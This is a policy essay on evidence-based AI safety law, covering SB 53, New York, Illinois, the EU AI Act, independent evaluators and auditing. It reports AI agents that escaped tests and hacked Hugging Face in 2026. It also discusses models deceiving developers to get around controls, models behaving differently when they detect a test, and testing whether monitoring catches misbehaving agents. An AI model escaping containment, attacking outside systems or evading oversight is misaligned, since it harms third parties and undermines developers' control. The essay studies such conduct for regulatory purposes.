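Waiting for demonstrated danger makes sense when a test can detect the danger reliably, early cases do limited damage, and the developer can respond quickly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a filter within days of learning that users are abusing the model. Waiting makes much less sense for a company that is about to publish a model's weights, because it can't recall them.

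Requiring a safety case makes sense when a danger is plausible but hard to measure, a single failure could be terrible, and the safeguards impose little burden. The classifiers of May 2025 fit this description. They sometimes blocked legitimate questions, but customers could still use the model for nearly everything else. If the required response is to stop development, however, the same trigger amounts to a ban for any developer that cannot determine whether its model is dangerous.

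Forecasts are useful when a danger follows a measurable trend and the response, such as protecting model weights against state hackers, would take too long to prepare if developers waited for a test result. Because forecasts are often wrong, they justify preparation more easily than prohibition. A developer could start building a safeguard when it expects a model to gain a dangerous ability within a year, turn the safeguard on when it can no longer show that the model lacks the ability, and withdraw the model if someone demonstrates that the safeguard has failed.

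A commitment triggered by test results does not help with a danger it leaves out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August report did not treat hacking as one of its core threats. Anthropic considered hacking less likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, but tests had given some of the clearest evidence of new abilities in that field.

### When a law sets the trigger

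A company that sets its own trigger will tend to set it too high, because other people bear most of the harm. In the invented example of the $1 billion law that averts a fifth of a $100 billion harm, acting is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 5 percent. A company that paid the same $1 billion but bore only a tenth of the harm would wait until the probability was above 50 percent. A legislature can take the whole harm into account when it sets the trigger.

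A law can also bind competitors, which answers Karnofsky's main objection to pausing alone. But a national law would still leave foreign developers outside its reach free to continue. Anthropic says that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to make safety arguments and whether those arguments were good enough. Third parties would also face less of the pressure that Karnofsky described, because they would not lose their own product if they found danger. They would need enough access and expertise to judge the evidence.

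Writing these commitments into law would make them less flexible, because a legislature might take years to correct a mistake. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Some revisions weakened it, but others corrected mistakes. For example, the original policy required tests every three months, and the company found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

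Laws such as California's SB 53 avoid some of this difficulty by requiring developers to publish a framework and leaving much of its content to them. A company then has a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. A law that sets the trigger itself has to state who judges the evidence, and what a developer must do while the result is unclear, which SB 1047 did not. A phrase like "observe or expect" would also need revising, because a regulator can't observe what executives privately expect. The law could instead refer to what a reasonable developer with the same internal data would have expected, and require the company to keep its forecasts so that someone can check them.

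## Laws designed to produce evidence

A law that ties duties to test results achieves little if the results don't exist or the company keeps them private. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that governments that want evidence-based AI policy should begin with laws that produce evidence. Governments don't need to prove that AI is dangerous before passing these laws, since the purpose of the laws is to help find out whether it is.

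### Why ignorance favours some rules

The argument depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive because it limits what companies may sell, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules on AI, though not always. They say the opposite is true of process rules, because delaying them prolongs the ignorance used to justify the delay.

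In the example of the invented $1 billion law, when the chance of harm was 4 percent, a good test of whether the harm was coming was worth about $510 million. Suppose a disclosure rule has a one-in-five chance of producing equally good evidence and otherwise produces nothing useful. The rule would be worth about $100 million, even if it prevented no harm directly.

To be justified, a process rule must also reduce the ignorance that motivates it, and at least one report it could produce must be able to change a decision. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents easily meets these conditions because companies can usually tell when one has happened, but a duty to report the probability that a model has hidden aims does not, because nobody knows how to measure it.

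Some process rules also limit what companies may do. If a law requires an outside evaluation before release and no qualified evaluator is available, the developer can't release its model. Justifying such a rule takes stronger evidence than justifying a requirement to fill in a form.

### What each rule would reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for laws designed to produce evidence. The table groups the objectives by the kind of evidence they would yield and compares them with California's SB 53.

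| Evidence | Objectives | What SB 53 includes |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building what | Registering models; documenting their basic features; documenting computing use | Basic features |
| What the dangers are | Government AI institutes; companies' own risk assessments; outside risk assessments | Companies' own assessments, and disclosure of any outsiders' role |
| What companies do about the dangers | Plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures | Plans and security measures |
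| What happens in use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content | Incident reports |
| Whether companies' accounts are true | Access to documents; comparing companies' documents in court; whistleblower protection | Redacted documents, and protection for some employees |

These kinds of evidence are more useful together, because incident reports can show whether risk assessments were accurate, a check that AI policy badly lacks. Suppose companies assess 50 models and give each at most a 2 percent chance of a serious incident within a year. If those estimates are right, there should be about one incident at most. Six would show that the assessments were far too optimistic.

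In February 2025, Casper and colleagues judged that the EU fully met nine of the objectives and partly met five. The United States fully met one, by having an AI safety institute, and had proposals that would partly meet two others. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

Most of the objectives require companies to write things down, which they may otherwise have good reason to avoid. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a lawsuit over a car fire, in which Ford's internal communications counted against it. If the law requires every developer to document its risks, a company can't protect itself by keeping no records.

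However, people may be less candid in a document that a court will read. American aviation deals with this by sparing pilots some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA. Casper and colleagues want courts to use the documents. That would give companies a reason to improve their safety practices, but also to word their reports defensively. A law could shield prompt incident reports while leaving companies liable for what they promised in their safety plans.

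### Cost, creep and empty reports

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that 15 sets of paperwork would burden developers. They argue that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones, and that the largest companies have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. The burden also depends on which companies the law covers. If compliance costs $5 million a year and the law applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, each company would spend less than 1 percent of its revenue on compliance.

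A second worry is regulatory creep, in which light rules lead to heavier ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring only disclosures and leaving room for experimentation. Casper and colleagues respond to the worry about creep by arguing that a government will go further only if the reports persuade people that it should, and that a democracy should not be protected from information.

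California has already provided a test of this worry. Fourteen months after signing SB 53, Newsom was promoting mandatory standards and a power to shut models down. The stated reason was a series of incidents in which models had escaped from tests, the best-known of which fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. People who had warned of creep could cite this sequence, but the incidents changed the politics and would probably have done so without the law.

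Casper and colleagues don't address the risk that officials will misread the reports. Suppose one company reviews all of its agents' work and finds 30 incidents. Another company's agents do the same amount of work, but it reviews only a tenth of it and finds five. The second company has probably had about 50 incidents, but it looks six times safer. If regulators act on the raw numbers, they will punish the first company for reviewing more, and other companies will learn to review less. Reports should therefore include how much work the company reviewed.

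A company can also comply with a reporting law while disclosing little. It might write that it tested a model extensively and considers the risk acceptable. A useful report would state, for example, that testers spent 400 hours on 30 dangerous tasks, that the model completed two, and that the company would have added filters if the model had completed five. An outsider could try to repeat those tests, compare the results with a competitor's, and hold the company to its five-task threshold. The legislature's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 lets each developer decide much of what its reports contain.

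### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

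When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must explain the redactions in general terms.

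The bill gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

The law forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, but it protects fewer people than its supporters wanted. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

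SB 53 omits the most contested part of SB 1047, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It also omits the yearly outside audits in an earlier draft. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

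### Trust but verify

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice. The guide presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions so that officials can check it. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

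So far, the law has done more to establish trust than to provide verification. Singer and colleagues write that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also list practical choices the state must make early, such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These choices may matter more than the statute's wording. For example, if the state had only three people to read 500 incident reports, they could easily miss the most important one.

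### The incidents that did not count

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state said that OpenAI's breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

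The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the damage is enormous. The only other kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the clause on deception could have applied, and its conditions are strict.

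A law that requires reports only of injuries produces very little evidence. Suppose AI agents escape 20 times a year and one escape in 100 injures someone. The state will receive no reports in about 82 percent of years. If escapes double to 40 a year, it will still receive none in 67 percent of years, so officials would probably not notice the change. They would see it clearly if the law required reports of every escape.

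Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that the state should have adopted the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill might well have required a report on the Hugging Face hack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and lawyers could have argued about whether the hack did.

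OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The request is useful but narrow. It would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as had just happened. It might not cover an agent that escaped and shut down a hospital's website without reading any confidential data.

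Newsom's administration went much further in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline standards written by the state, independent testing from training through deployment, and wider incident reporting. It would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Wider reporting is process regulation and needs little evidence. A limit on AI research is a highly substantive rule, and the incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere are weak evidence for it because they involved agents escaping from tests rather than improving themselves.

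### New York, Illinois and Washington

FPF's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Like SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish their safety practices. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Officials learn of incidents sooner under the shorter deadline, but a company may not know much after three days. A law could require a brief notice within 72 hours and a full account later.

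Illinois has added the audits that California dropped. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California auditing bill, describes the Illinois law, SB 315. Each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has substantially complied, and must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary. The auditor must explain its methods, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, and the public gets a summary.

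*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the generally pro-free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a growing consensus around published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But it reports that the federal government has actively opposed state laws on the most advanced models.

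In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national version, the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a federally licensed organisation twice a year to verify their compliance and assess whether their safety frameworks are adequate. In mid-November, Newsom was still complaining that Washington had created no meaningful oversight.

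### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires more evidence than the American laws do, and it gives regulators more power to obtain it. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Because the Act requires state-of-the-art methods, it doesn't need to be amended when better tests are developed, but the best available test may still be a poor one.

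The European Commission can appoint independent experts to help it use its new power to evaluate models. It can also fine a company for withholding requested information, so it can investigate without first showing that a model is dangerous. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, while California's is $1 million per violation.

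The escapes of summer 2026 were the first test of these powers. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches, including whether any EU-based organisation was affected. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

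It is also unclear whether the Act applies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question in October, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the answer. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they were running laboratory tests. The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory test once an agent is attacking real companies, or that the two developers failed to assess this risk properly.

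California and the EU both wrote laws mainly about models that companies release, but some of the most important evidence in 2026 came from models that companies were still testing.

### What outside evaluators need

The companies that write these reports have a stake in what regulators conclude, so someone else has to check the reports. Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that reliable evaluations would let governments decide faster and more confidently, and would help businesses trust and adopt AI. But a company can give an evaluator access without the public learning anything reliable. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of that access useful.

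Independent evaluators' access improved in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

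METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. It can publish its findings, whereas examiners usually keep theirs confidential. But examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR also has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and a company could decline to renew such an agreement after a damaging report. A law that guaranteed access would remove that pressure on the evaluator.

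Independence also depends on money and careers. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules that would bar evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer. With government or pooled funding, evaluators would not depend on any one company. Their staff can still hope for a job at the company they are evaluating, and people do move between outside organizations and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

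Even an independent evaluator with full access needs a good method. Suppose two evaluators want to know whether a company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. One interviews the engineers, who say that it would. The other secretly plants 20 examples of bad behaviour, and the monitoring catches 12. The second evaluator can estimate that the monitoring misses about 40 percent of such cases (95 percent confidence interval roughly 19 to 64 percent). Another evaluator could repeat the test, and the company could see which examples its monitoring missed.

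The right to publish matters because readers can't interpret a favourable report if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. Redactions are less damaging than a veto, but they can still leave readers unable to judge a report, as when Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's June proposal would let evaluators say whether they considered the redactions appropriate. Giving the unredacted version to a regulator would be better still, since the regulator could use its legal powers to check both the company and the evaluator.

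### What an audit can certify

News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning what auditing involves. Some proposals would make a model's release depend on the result. Amodei, who had earlier preferred disclosure rules, compared AI models to airplanes in a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis of SB 813. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most advanced models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high standards.

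AI auditors lack the decades of crash data and well-understood engineering that aviation inspectors can rely on. Even if the best available tests find nothing, an auditor can't honestly certify that a model is safe, because the tests may miss dangerous abilities and the model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. If the law requires a certificate anyway, auditors will either refuse to sign, which effectively bans the model, or certify the model as safe without enough evidence.

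An auditor can certify narrower claims, such as that the company did what it promised: it ran the tests, kept the security measures in its framework and reported its incidents. Illinois requires roughly this. Auditors can check this from records and interviews, even if the science of evaluation is immature. But a company with a weak framework can pass easily, because the auditor checks it against its own promises.

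An auditor can also judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR did this when it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but found the evidence inadequate. A regulator can use such a finding even though METR did not certify anything about the models. In June, Anthropic proposed reviews of this kind, covering how rigorous a risk report is and whether the evaluator disagrees with its main claims.

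Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a formal version of this idea, written for organisations that use AI. They define Conf(*D* | *E*) as the justified confidence that a decision *D* is right given the evidence *E*, and would take the decision only when

Conf(*D* | *E*) > τ(*D*).

The threshold τ(*D*) is an evidence standard that the organisation has to set in advance, and it is higher when mistakes would be worse. In the paper's example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94 percent accurate. The first introduced it in a randomised rollout, recorded each time a doctor overruled it, and kept logs that outsiders can check. The second has only the accuracy figure. An auditor could certify that the first hospital has enough evidence to keep using the model and that the second does not.

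This is a sensible thing to ask of an AI auditor, but the formula doesn't specify how to calculate the confidence. Srivastava and Sah leave that to existing methods, such as probabilities or structured expert judgement, so two auditors could reach different answers from the same evidence. They would at least have to explain why, and a legislature would have to say how much confidence each decision needs.

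The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations have objected that the supply of AI auditors is "virtually non-existent" and that the field lacks agreed procedures, professional rules and resources. They are probably right that a strict mandate would now produce many poor audits. But few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to hire them.

California has tried to address this by first building a profession of AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813, which provides for specialised organisations to verify AI systems. According to the committee's July description of SB 813, a state commission would write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that do much better, and would review them every year. Part of the higher standard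 is whether a system keeps its risk at an appropriate level. No auditor can yet judge this reliably for the most advanced models, so certifying that they meet the standard could create false confidence.

### Protection for independent researchers

Official evaluators will miss some flaws, and outsiders are the first to find many of them. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed this. Outside researchers who test AI models may break a company's terms of service, which often forbid getting around safeguards. The company can close their accounts, and they may worry about being sued under anti-hacking laws.

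A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document whether they have one, but a company could comply by reporting that it has none. A stronger law would prevent companies from suing or banning researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws privately first, not accessing other people's data, and not publishing usable instructions for causing harm. SB 53's protections are for employees, so they don't help outside researchers. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on problems such as bias.

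The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. The conditions address much of this problem, since someone who sells a method for getting around a filter has broken them. Companies could also ask researchers to register before trying the most dangerous requests. It would be better for an independent body to decide who may register, because a company could exclude its critics.

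Outside researchers can help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose a company finds 40 flaws in a model and independent researchers find 30, of which 20 are on the company's list. The company has found two thirds of the researchers' flaws, so it has probably found about two thirds of all flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Together the two groups have found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered. The true number will be higher if both groups tend to miss the same difficult flaws. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, but no one can apply it to AI models unless both groups disclose what they found.

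### What the laws have produced so far

The clearest result is that large developers must now by law publish safety frameworks and follow them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments that the public can monitor and the state can enforce. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly, though the company can still change its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons.

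Incident reporting has produced much less public evidence. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. The public therefore doesn't know how many reports the state has received or whether any of them changed an official's mind. Most of what people learned about escaped agents in 2026 came from voluntary company disclosures, outside evaluators and journalists. Illinois's yearly audits are too new to show whether they find anything that companies had not already admitted.

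Researchers will find it hard to measure whether the laws make anyone safer. Comparing states with different rules is unlikely to help, because the same few companies fall under all three state laws and each will probably follow the strictest rule everywhere. Very few companies are close to the $500 million revenue threshold, so comparing those just above it with those just below is unlikely to help either. The most practical test may be to check, after each serious incident, whether a report required by law had warned of it. No required report is known to have warned of the Hugging Face hack.
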